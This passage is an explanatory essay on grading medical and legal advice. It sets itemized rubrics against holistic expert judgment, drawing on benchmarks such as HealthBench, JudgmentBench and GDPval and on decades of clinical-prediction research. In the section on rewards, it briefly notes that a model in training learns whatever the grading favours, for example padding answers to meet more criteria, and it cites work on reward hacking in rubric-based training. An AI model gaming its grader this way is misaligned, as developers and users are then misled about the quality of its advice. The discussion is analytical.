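# Clinical and legal judgment that itemized grading criteria miss

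## How expert answers are graded: by criteria and as a whole

Doctors and lawyers give much of their advice in prose, and there are two main ways to grade it. An expert can list beforehand what a good answer should contain and check the answer against each item, or read the answer through and judge it as a whole. Medical and legal educators have long used both methods. The choice matters more now that developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also use both to test their models on medical and legal questions and to train them.

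Two invented answers show what a list can miss. A woman of 62 writes that for two days her jaw has ached whenever she climbs the stairs, and asks what it could be. She gets this reply:

> Jaw ache has many causes. The most common are grinding the teeth at night and a strained joint, and soft food and a warm compress usually help. A tooth infection is also possible, so you should book a dental check-up. Less often, jaw pain that comes on with physical effort is caused by a heart problem. If that might be you, you should call an ambulance.

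A plausible list of criteria for this question would include common causes, possible heart trouble, advice to call an ambulance, some self-care and plain language. The reply meets them all. A doctor would still fault it, because the woman has already said that the pain comes with effort, and the sentence she needs comes last, after the warm compress. The reply also lacks a question about whether she is in pain right now.

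In the legal case, the head of a company has signed an agreement to sell it. The sale closes in six weeks, and she asks her lawyer whether she may pay her best engineer a bonus to stay until then.

> The agreement bars pay increases outside the ordinary course of business until closing, except for payments that the buyer approves in writing or that appear on the disclosure schedule. A breach could entitle the buyer to refuse to close.

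This reply also states the rule, both exceptions and the consequence of a breach, so it would get full marks on a plausible list of criteria. A senior lawyer would probably send it back. The client can pay the bonus if it is on the disclosure schedule (the list of known exceptions attached to the contract), but the junior who wrote the reply neither checked nor asked whether it was. The client also wants to keep an engineer, and the reply omits the obvious step of asking the buyer for consent today.

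### Grading by criteria

A *criterion* is one checkable statement about an answer, which a grader marks as met or not met, or gives a few points. A *rubric* is the list of criteria with their points, and a *task-specific rubric* is one written for a single case or question. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish "analytic" rubrics, which have a score for each of several broad dimensions such as clarity, from finer-grained "atomic" rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no statements.

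They class HealthBench, a prominent medical example, as atomic. Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released it in May 2025. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and the physician-written rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. When someone runs the test, a *model grader*, a language model used in place of a physician, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

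Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the scoring. Every criterion carries between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. A criterion with negative points describes a fault, so a reply "meets" it by committing the fault. The score is then

**score = points of all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points**

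One of their cases shows the arithmetic. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed. The team has given clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure is still dropping. The rubric has four criteria, one of them negative:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
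| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives the specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The reply earns −3 of a possible 25 points, or −0.12, which becomes 0 because Ravichandran and colleagues clip scores to the range from 0 to 1. The rubric has a criterion for order, so the same reply would have earned 17 points (0.68) if it had opened with an instruction to call the emergency team, but 7 points (0.28) if that instruction had come in the tenth sentence.

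Legal benchmarks work in much the same way. *PLawBench* (2026) scores models on legal practice tasks by dividing the points earned on all items by the maximum possible. Its developers chose their model grader by comparing several candidates' marks with those of three legal experts. Harvey, a legal AI company, has a private collection, BigLaw Bench, with rubrics that award points for structure, style and substance and deduct them for invented facts or irrelevant material.

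### Grading as a whole

In *holistic grading*, the expert judges the whole answer without adding up items. One form is the *overall rating*, a single mark on a scale for the whole performance, which medical educators call a global rating. Law examiners similarly read a long case solution and give it one grade, which in Germany ranges from 0 to 18 points. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, calls this unstructured marking the default in law.

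The other form is the *pairwise comparison*, in which the expert reads two answers and says which is better without scoring either. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with rubric scoring on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench. One of the tasks is an email to a client about what a company may do between signing a deal and closing it, much like the invented case of the engineer's bonus. The 51 practising lawyers received three answers to each task they took on. Each lawyer scored the answers with the rubric on some tasks and chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs on others.

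Yang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model to turn many such choices into a ranking. The model gives each answer a strength. The chance that an expert prefers answer A to answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so experts should prefer an answer of strength 3 to one of strength 1 three times in four. Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the experts' actual choices most probable, and sorting the answers by strength gives the ranking.

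A ranking has no pass mark. The best of three poor answers still comes first, so graders have to judge separately whether it is good enough for a client. Models can also make these comparisons, and Yang and colleagues had several do so alongside the lawyers.

### How a grade becomes a reward

A *reward* is the number that training pushes a model to raise. With a rubric, the model writes several answers to the same question, a model grader checks each one against the criteria, and a formula turns the verdicts into one number per answer. Training then makes answers like the high scorers more likely and answers like the low scorers less likely. With pairwise comparisons, developers first use people's choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores any new answer by how likely people are to prefer it. They then train the language model to raise that score. Direct preference optimization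 skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the pairs. Either way, the model learns to produce whatever the grading favours. For example, a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, which is one reason some evaluators correct scores for length.

### The qualities in dispute

The debate over the two grading methods is mostly about six qualities of good advice. An adviser should put the urgent or decisive point first, and small merits should not outweigh a grave error. If a missing fact would change the answer, the adviser should ask for it. Stated confidence should match how often such statements prove true (*calibration*). The adviser should explain the same finding differently to a frightened patient and a fellow surgeon. In a *preference-sensitive decision*, where several options are defensible, the advice should follow the patient's values or the client's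 goals. A correct conclusion should rest on sound reasoning, because an adviser who was right by luck may be wrong in the next case.

Rubric writers know about these qualities. Three of HealthBench's seven themes cover asking for missing context, responding under uncertainty, and fitting the language to a lay or professional reader. It is harder to tell how much of each quality is lost when they break it into yes-or-no statements.

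### Where a rubric score can go wrong

When an expert thinks poorly of an answer that scored well on a rubric, the fault may lie in the criteria, in how their scores were combined, or with the grader. Each needs a different fix.

If the last two sentences of the reply about the aching jaw were moved to the top, a doctor would much prefer it, but it would still meet exactly the same criteria. Both versions would therefore get the same score, however many points each criterion is worth and however careful the grader is. The rubric needs a criterion for order, such as the item in the haemophilia case that requires the call for help within the first sentences.

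In other cases the list is adequate and every verdict is right, but the rule for adding points is wrong. A reply in the haemophilia case with correct advice on fluids and the exact dose of clotting factor, but no call for help, would earn 15 points and lose 10. It would score 0.20, although many doctors would fail it outright. Changing the formula can also change the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a training formula that also credits a model for each fault it avoids, and divides by the total of all points, positive and negative alike. With the same criteria and verdicts, the original haemophilia reply would get 7 out of 35, or 0.20, under that formula, where the HealthBench rule gave it 0.

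Several researchers have tried other scoring rules. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 equally weighted criteria per case, argue that an average can reward scattered partial correctness. Their main score therefore gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten criteria. They based that threshold on answers written by physicians, which met 10.19 criteria on average. This low figure suggests that a long list includes much that a competent doctor leaves out. They acknowledge that the threshold still treats a missed safety check like any other missed item. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes that, when criteria depend on one another, an answer should get less credit for a later step if it has not earned credit for the step before it. A legal memo would then get less credit for calculating the damages from a breach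 that its writer never established. The paper notes that this method cannot recover a criterion that the rubric omits.

Graders also misapply good criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of several model graders with the majority view of three stronger models, on answers to 1,000 medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of verdicts, and it gave undue credit more often (10.3%) than it withheld due credit (6.8%). A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 92.1%. In their training runs, the largest group of undue credits, about a third, went to answers that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The panel is only a stand-in for expert opinion, and physicians also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that they differ about whether answers meet HealthBench criteria, mostly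 in ways specific to the case.

Another example from Ravichandran and colleagues concerns a man with a blood pressure of 142/89. Their own company's assistant called this slightly elevated and recommended changes to prevent progression to hypertension. American and European guidelines already place such a reading in the hypertensive range, if later measurements confirm it. The answer nevertheless got all five points for being factually correct, safe and complete. It is unclear whether the fault lies with the grader or with the criterion, which combined three separate demands.

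Mahmoud and colleagues partly separate the grader's effect from the rubric's. They keep the rubric fixed and replace a weak grader with a strong panel, so any change in the score comes from the grader. Then they ask strong judges to compare answers without the rubric, and any remaining disagreement points to the rubric's design. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic graders, draws the same distinction and concludes from their results that a better grader does not fix a badly specified rubric. But removing the rubric removes both the list of criteria and the method of adding them up, so the comparison cannot show which one caused the disagreement. Finding out requires testing whether another way of adding up the existing criteria would rank the answers as the expert does. If none would, something is missing from the list.

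## The case for itemized criteria

Defenders of rubrics can accept that no list of criteria is complete. They argue that an expert who judges an answer as a whole will usually do worse, because it is hard to weigh many things at once. Most of their evidence comes from psychology, where researchers have long compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas.

### Adding up items against expert intuition

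Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed these comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his conclusion that the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one of the studies. Meehl had between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. He warned that nearly all the studies involved predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and that he knew little about the clinicians' skill.

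An early example is the sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois, which Grove and Meehl (1996) describe in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many favored success or failure. Predictions of success based on the count were right 76% of the time, slightly less often than those of two prison psychiatrists (85% and 80%). Predictions of failure based on the count were right 69% of the time, compared with only 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also leave doubtful cases undecided, whereas the count could not.

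Another study in Meehl's book comes closer to grading with a rubric. Skilled readers of case files rated several fairly complex factors in the records of clients' first interviews. A crude index of their ratings correlated at .52 with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The same readers also used the interviews to make yes-or-no predictions of whether each client would progress. Those predictions were worthless, and the readers did not agree with one another.

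Dawes's explanation, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), is that experts are good at choosing what to look for and scoring each item, but bad at combining the scores. One of his examples is a study of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors scored features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' feature scores did predict survival.

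Dawes also found that a formula can do well without carefully chosen weights. The University of Oregon had three figures for each applicant to its psychology graduate programme: a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. The task was to predict how highly the faculty would later rate 111 of the students it admitted. Dawes compares the result with those of other studies, three of which are included here. The numbers are correlations with the outcome.

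| Outcome to predict | Human judges (average) | Items weighted equally | Weights fitted to data, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, judged by clinical psychologists | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois graduate students | .33 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon graduate students | .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by the Oregon admissions committee | .19 | .48 | .38 |

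The committee's .19 is based on only 23 students, and the judges in the second and third rows were students themselves. But equal weights beat the human judges in every row.

Equal weights do well partly because fitted weights are unstable. A formula fitted to a small sample also fits the random variation in that sample, and Dawes estimates that it needs 15 to 20 cases per item before it beats equal weights. In the table, fitted weights do better only in the first row, where researchers had 861 patients and 11 test scores for each.

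The exact weights also matter less than one would expect. Suppose two graders score the same answers on two unrelated items, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. One grader uses X + 2Y and the other 2X + Y. The covariance of their totals is 2 + 2 = 4 and the variance of each total is 1 + 4 = 5, so the totals correlate at 4/5, or .80, although the graders disagree about which item matters more. If X and Y themselves correlate at .5, the correlation between the totals rises to about .93. Dawes and a colleague tried 10,000 sets of random weights per study, fixing only whether each item counted for or against. On average, these weights beat the judges in all four rows.

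This suggests that rubric writers should spend less time deciding whether a criterion deserves five points or seven, and more time deciding which criteria to include. But Dawes expects simple addition to work when a higher score on one item is a good sign whatever the other items show, and medical advice often doesn't meet that condition. In the haemophilia case, the right dose of clotting factor is worth much less if nobody calls for help.

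In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a much larger meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl, who had described the same meta-analysis in 1996, report that it covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with 617 separate comparisons. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and they never had less. Grove and Meehl counted a study for one side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinicians and 64 were roughly level. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference. Weighted formulas did best, though, and simple sums of raw scores did less well, which is a caution against relying too much on equal weights.

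The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes hand their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve", though they add that finding the formula takes expertise. Grove and Meehl argue that using both expert judgment and a formula still requires choosing between them when they disagree, since a dean cannot both admit and reject the same applicant. In one of Meehl's studies, counsellors who saw a formula's prediction before predicting college freshmen's grades tended to do worse than the formula alone, although the difference was of borderline significance.

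The best reply is that all these studies had an outcome to check against, and a grade for advice often has none. If a lawyer tells the client with the engineer to ask the buyer for consent, nobody learns what would have happened under different advice. Dawes did consider decisions without a measurable outcome. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers got the policymakers to name what mattered (stopping an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders) and had ballistics experts score each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally, and the city council accepted the bullet that scored best overall. The procedure separated questions of value from questions of fact, as a good rubric can, but the council's acceptance does not prove that the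 three items were the right ones.

Another difficulty with the Oregon result is that the formula predicted the faculty's overall ratings, so holistic judgment served as the standard. Forecasting is also a different task from grading. The admissions committee had to guess at years of a student's future, much of it down to chance, while a doctor grading a reply about jaw pain has the whole reply in front of her. The results for the case readers and the biopsies are better evidence for rubrics, because the experts' item scores beat their own overall judgments. But these results show only that experts can be poor at combining items, and a grader may well be better at it when reading a page of advice.

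### Reasons that someone can contest

The second argument would hold even if holistic graders were just as accurate. A grade can decide whether someone enters a profession, so the candidate should be able to see the reasons for it and object. Nagl develops this argument from German examination law. Examiners there must give a candidate the essential reasons for the grade. If the candidate raises a substantiated objection, the same examiners must reconsider. Courts leave examiners some freedom on matters such as persuasiveness and structure, but check that they read the whole script correctly, applied the same standards to every candidate and kept improper considerations out.

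Nagl derives eight requirements from these rules, European data protection and AI law, and research on educational measurement. The score should reflect legal skill rather than length or style, and should not change much with the grader or the day. It should come with reasons. The grader should not mark a defensible alternative solution wrong. Padding and other tricks should not raise the score. The method has to be affordable for large numbers of answers. Students should learn what they missed, and the examiner should stay in control of the standard and the decision.

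On this basis Nagl concludes that rubrics should be the default, while acknowledging that the lawyers in JudgmentBench ordered answers by quality much better when they compared them in pairs. A comparison alone gives the writer no reason tied to a standard and no advice on what to improve, and an answer's rank can change when the other answers change. The junior lawyer who wrote the reply about the engineer's bonus can do little with a rank of ninth out of twelve. If the grader instead marks "checks whether the disclosure schedule lists the bonus" as not met, the junior can fix the reply or point to the sentence that the grader overlooked. A rubric also makes mistakes in the standard easier to fix, because examiners who find a faulty criterion can correct it, record the change and regrade every script.

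But this argument supports giving reasons more directly than it supports rubrics. As Nagl points out, German law does not require a rubric. Candidates have no right to a justification of every point, and an examiner may depart from a point scheme. An examiner who grades holistically can write a paragraph of reasons, and someone who compares two answers can explain the choice. Nagl objects to comparisons without reasons, and he notes that nobody has tested comparisons against fixed reference answers with a reason for each criterion. Item-by-item marks can also look easier to verify than they are. A grader can quote the passage that earned a point, but the quotation doesn't prove that the passage meets the criterion.

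Nagl also warns against simply counting how many of the eight requirements each method meets, because several of the requirements favour explicit standards from the outset. He discloses that he works on rubric-based model graders, which may bias his reading.

Unlike an examinee, a chatbot has no right to reasons for its grade, so a rubric for grading a model is useful mainly because it helps developers find faults. In their survey, Chen and colleagues argue that a single overall score gives developers too little to work with. They want criteria that are written in plain language, organized, separate from one another and independently checkable. If a model loses points on emergency advice, its developer then knows what to improve. But this helps only with faults that the rubric covers, and the developer of a model that wrote the reply about the aching jaw would have seen no problem.

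### Criteria that nobody has written yet

A defender of rubrics can also answer that case by adding the missing criterion. "Puts the possible heart problem before the harmless causes" is easy to write and check. On this view, experts who say that a quality cannot be listed have often not yet tried to list it.

Dawes writes that in 1970 he suggested his university use a point system to divide fellowship cuts among departments, and was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realized it could not defend cuts made by intuition. The story shows that the committee needed a system, but it doesn't show that the points captured everything that mattered.

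Grove and Meehl suggest that where a clinician beats the formula, researchers can look for missing items by asking what information the clinician used, then add it. Researchers can also record case conferences and note which facts people cite for or against a decision. To apply this approach to grading advice, they could collect pairs of answers in which an expert prefers the one with the lower rubric score, ask why, and turn each reason into a criterion. Chen and colleagues report that developers already write rubrics from the differences between competing answers and from past failures. Some rubrics also cover things that users expect but never ask for.

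The items don't have to be simple facts either. A 1941 study described by Grove and Meehl used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in the Freudian sense. Depending on the outcome category, the scale was right for 46% to 90% of patients and the psychiatric staff for 34% to 52%. The scale did better in all five categories, although its author had set the weights by judgment. A rubric could likewise include an item on whether the tone suits a frightened patient, if the grader can tell.

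As it stands, though, the claim is almost impossible to disprove, because its defenders can blame any failure on a missing criterion. A fair test needs a fixed list. Experts would add criteria for a set of cases until they had nothing left to add. Other graders, who did not know which answers the experts preferred, would then apply the list to new answers to the same cases. The list could not include a criterion such as "shows good judgment", because that is the overall verdict under another name.

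The claim would be false for that kind of advice if the experts agreed about which answers were better, the list's scores kept failing to match their preference however the points were added, and further rounds of new criteria failed to close the gap on fresh answers. If the experts disagreed, the test would be inconclusive because there would be no shared judgment for the list to capture.

Even Nagl, who favours rubrics, accepts that weighing, judgment and persuasiveness may be hard to capture in criteria fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues cite work in which fixed rubrics did not approximate complex rewards well. Rubrics also require expert time, and Nagl reports that each task in PLawBench took about three hours, including the rubric. If every new batch of answers reveals another missing criterion, an expert still has to read the answers as a whole to find it.

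Dawes himself notes that a chess grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert does, but knows which ones to look at. An adviser's skill may likewise lie in knowing which questions to ask. The writer of a task-specific rubric can name in advance a question the adviser should ask, but a very good adviser may ask a better one that the writer never thought of.

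## The case for holistic expert grading

Defenders of holistic grading think such surprises are normal in expert work. They say an experienced doctor or lawyer can recognize a good answer that she could not have described beforehand, so she should judge the answer itself. Their arguments concern what experts know, how the parts of an answer affect one another, what it takes to apply a criterion, and how courts judge professionals.

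### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. One of his examples, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is a medical student on a course in reading chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs with a few blotches between them, and the specialist seems to be making up the rest. The student begins to see the details after some weeks of listening to the specialist and looking at new cases, and would not have learned to see them from the specialist's words alone.

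The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an operations researcher at Berkeley, applied a similar idea to skill in general. Their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at a fixed speed because an instructor gave her that rule, while an expert responds to the whole situation and usually consults no rule. The brothers argue that an expert who is asked for her rules falls back on the ones she learned as a beginner. A rubric written from her answers would then describe competent advice and leave out what makes hers better.

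In one experiment, the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers read out at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong play doesn't require conscious calculation, although the experiment tested only one player. Chess players can also correct their intuitions using the result of each game, whereas lawyers often have no outcome to check their advice against.

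Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, considers university tasks that have no single right answer, including clinical consultations and client interviews. He argues that any list of criteria for such work is a sample from a larger pool. Public rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he once gathered more than 50 from published lists and could have found others. Some essays will therefore have important features that the chosen criteria do not cover. A marker can often name the missing criterion after reading the essay, but Sadler, following Polanyi on tacit knowledge, says that in other cases it may be impossible to name even in principle.

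Only a quality that experts can recognize but not describe would conclusively refute defenders of rubrics, and it is hard to show that one exists. A grader who prefers an answer but can't say why may have noticed something subtle, or may simply like the style. If other experts independently choose the same answer, it is more likely that the grader noticed something subtle, though they could all share a preference for long answers.

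Sadler proposes a test for whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or invent an outstanding piece of work that falls short on some of the criteria, or a mediocre one that does well on all of them. The list for the aching jaw fails this test because a mediocre response can do well on every criterion.

Sadler's own evidence comes from conversations with academics. They described work they considered brilliant that would not have earned top marks on every criterion, and work that scored well on every criterion but seemed mediocre to them. They commonly adjusted the criterion scores until the total matched the grade they thought right, though Sadler does not count how often this happened. These adjustments show that markers trust their overall judgment more than the criteria, but not that they are right to. He also concedes that holistic marking has serious faults.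 An average essay looks worse after several good ones, markers let what they know of a student affect the grade, and their standards drift as they work through a pile. He expects criterion-by-criterion marking to share at least some of these faults.

Sadler argues from what each method could do if people applied it without error. A holistic judgment can take in everything that a list can and more, so he considers it the truer method. But having more information does not guarantee that people will use it well. The case readers in Meehl's book also had the whole interview in front of them, and their overall predictions were still worse than a crude index of their own ratings.

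### Parts that affect one another

One argument for holistic grading is that itemized criteria can miss interactions between parts of an answer. For example, a man with angina asks what he can take for his chest pain and for erectile dysfunction. Nitroglycerin relieves angina, and sildenafil (Viagra) treats erectile dysfunction, but doctors do not combine them because together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Under a rubric that gives five points for an effective drug for each complaint, an answer that recommends both drugs would earn ten points.

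| The answer recommends | Points | What a doctor would think |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 0 | Unhelpful |
| Nitroglycerin only | 5 | Helps with one complaint |
| Sildenafil only | 5 | Helps with the other |
| Both drugs | 10 | Dangerous |

No choice of points for the two drugs puts all four answers in the doctor's order. Suppose nitroglycerin earns *a* points and sildenafil earns *b*. An answer with both drugs earns *a* + *b*, and for this to be less than *a*, *b* must be negative. But then an answer that recommends only sildenafil scores below one that recommends nothing, which contradicts the doctor's order.

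The same thing can happen in a legal letter. A company asks its lawyer to explain in writing why it dismissed a manager. The file contains evidence that she falsified her expenses and that the company was abolishing her post, either of which might justify the dismissal. If the lawyer writes that dishonesty was the only reason, and two paragraphs later that the loss of the post was the only reason, the letter contradicts itself and a court may believe neither claim. Yet if the rubric has one item for each reason with its supporting evidence, this letter gets the highest score. A general penalty for inconsistent positions would also penalize lawyers who properly argue in the alternative, for example that there was no contract, but that if there was one, the client did not breach it.

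A rubric can express an interaction if someone writes a joint criterion. If recommending both drugs loses 15 points, the dangerous answer scores 5 + 5 − 15 = −5 and ranks last. The difficulty is the number of combinations. A list of *n* criteria has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six criteria and 435 for the 30 criteria that ClinConsensus uses per case. Sadler adds that six criteria have more than 40 combinations of three or more.

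These counts overstate the work, because most pairs are harmless and need no criterion. One general item, such as "recommends no drugs that are dangerous together", can also cover every pair of drugs. The person or model grading then needs some of the expertise that a full list would have supplied, because they have to know which drugs interact. Holistic graders can overlook interactions too. Pharmacies use software to check every pair of a patient's drugs because a busy professional may miss one. The argument therefore counts against simply adding up independent points, which also ignores their order in the answer, but it doesn't rule out rubrics with well-chosen joint criteria. Those rubrics can still miss combinations that nobody foresaw, which an expert reading the whole answer has at least a chance of catching.

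### Judgment within each criterion

Every grading criterion leaves some judgment to the grader, and a general item about dangerous drugs leaves a lot. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that a rule cannot determine how it should be applied, and that a second rule for applying the first would itself need to be applied. He remarked that a physician or a judge may know many excellent rules and still stumble in using them.

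The reply about the aching jaw ends, "If that might be you, you should call an ambulance." One grader may count this as meeting the criterion "advises the user to call an ambulance". Another may not, because the woman has already described pain on effort and the reply leaves her to work out whether the warning applies to her. The rubric writer could require unconditional advice to call, but that would penalize a better reply that first asked whether she was in pain at that moment and told her what to do in either case. Someone has to use judgment, either when writing the criterion or when applying it.

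Criteria for more important qualities tend to take more judgment to apply. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), seven law faculty members holistically graded 189 answers by older models (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus) and commented on 104 of them. When the models had no sample answers to imitate, the graders criticized 28% of the commented answers for their format and 36% for how they applied the law to the facts. With sample answers, criticism of format fell to 6%, but criticism of how the answers applied the law fell only to 31%. The criterion "applies the law to the facts" is easy to write, but deciding whether an answer meets it is much of an examiner's job. Each subject had only one grader, so the study could not test whether a second grader would have agreed.

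Sadler found that markers often agree on the overall grade but differ substantially on the individual criteria. A rubric therefore does not remove discretion. Its author chooses the criteria and the points, and the grader decides what counts as meeting each criterion.

But moving discretion to individual criteria can still be worthwhile. Two graders who disagree about the ambulance sentence know what they disagree about, which they may not if they only give the reply overall scores of 5 and 8. Some criteria, such as "gives the specific dose", also leave little to decide. The argument is most troubling for benchmarks in which experts write the rubric and a cheap model applies it, because the experts have done only part of the judging and the model needs some of their skill to do the rest.

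### How courts judge professionals

Defenders of holistic grading can also point to the law of professional negligence, in which courts rely on the opinion of other professionals instead of a fixed list of steps. Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat?* (2023) summarizes the English test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A doctor is not negligent in diagnosis or treatment if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. If responsible doctors are divided, she may follow either side. The test is a useful warning both to anyone who grades against one model solution and to a holistic grader who marks down every answer from a rival school of thought.

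*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limits this deference. A two-year-old boy in hospital had severe breathing difficulties and suffered a cardiac arrest after the doctor failed to come when called. She admitted that she should have come, but said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had. The court therefore had to decide whether omitting the tube would also have been negligent. isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* quotes the judgment, under which a doctor can be liable despite supportive professional opinion if the judge is not satisfied that the opinion is reasonable or responsible.

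Expert opinion must withstand logical scrutiny. According to Timms Law's *Bolitho Test*, the defence expert argued that the boy's symptoms did not suggest a progressive collapse, and that the small risk of total respiratory failure did not justify such an invasive procedure. The House of Lords did not find this illogical. Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected expert opinion to fail the test only rarely, according to a case summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University.

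The *Bolam* test is still in force. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist did not offer anti-inflammatory drugs to a man with chest pains because she judged them inappropriate. The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that *Bolam*, as qualified by *Bolitho*, determines which alternative treatments are reasonable, as Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains. A doctor still cannot tell the patient only about the treatment she prefers, and under *Montgomery* (2015) the profession does not decide which risks matter enough to mention.

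American courts give lawyers similar leeway, under a rule that many of them call judgmental immunity. A lawyer is not liable for an honest and informed judgment on an unsettled point of law, even if it later proves wrong. Two California cases about military pensions in divorce show why the judgment must be informed. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the state's supreme court upheld a $100,000 award against a lawyer who had not adequately researched whether his client had a claim to her husband's pension. In *Davis v. Damrell* (1981), an appeal court protected a lawyer who had studied a similar question and reached a reasoned view that the courts later rejected. Looking at the lawyer's care and not just the result makes sense because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a strong brief can lose due to bad facts or a judge's preferences.

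These rules support holistic grading less than they seem to. Courts usually examine a particular decision, such as whether to insert the tube, rather than the quality of a doctor's work as a whole. The rules also set only a minimum standard. Advice can be poor without being negligent, so *Bolam* does not help a grader choose between two acceptable answers. A lawyer who fails to research the question loses the protection for judgment, and a rubric could include that research as an item. *Bolitho* also implies that an expert's approval is not enough without reasons that an outsider can examine, and German law requires something similar of examiners.

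### GDPval: professionals comparing finished work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used holistic expert grading at OpenAI in *GDPval*. Their benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing, based on the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation received the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They could weigh style and relevance as well as correctness. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional's work in 47.6% of cases.

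The graders also explained their choices. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not fully followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. These explanations weaken the objection that holistic grading doesn't show developers what to fix.

But a win rate doesn't measure how bad a loss was. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review tasks GPT-5 had lost, the experts most often judged its work usable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that could cause physical harm. A further 23% favoured GPT-5's work over the human's.

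The professionals agreed with one another 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked winners at random. The agreement measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other does not. The blinding was also imperfect, because graders could sometimes guess which model had produced a document. For example, documents from OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok's occasionally included its name.

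GDPval also leaves out much of the work where the case for holistic grading is strongest. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. They also gave the full context in the prompt, so the benchmark barely tests an adviser's skill in finding a missing fact. GPT-5 did worse in a separate experiment with shorter prompts that omitted some of this context.

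Expert comparisons are expensive, so Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses a model as the judge in all its main comparisons on GDPval tasks. Three models it tried as judges agreed with one another in 72% to 77% of cases, but this does not show how often professionals would agree with them. The judge still chooses between two whole pieces of work, but it also receives the task's rubric.

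## The case for combining criteria with an overall judgment

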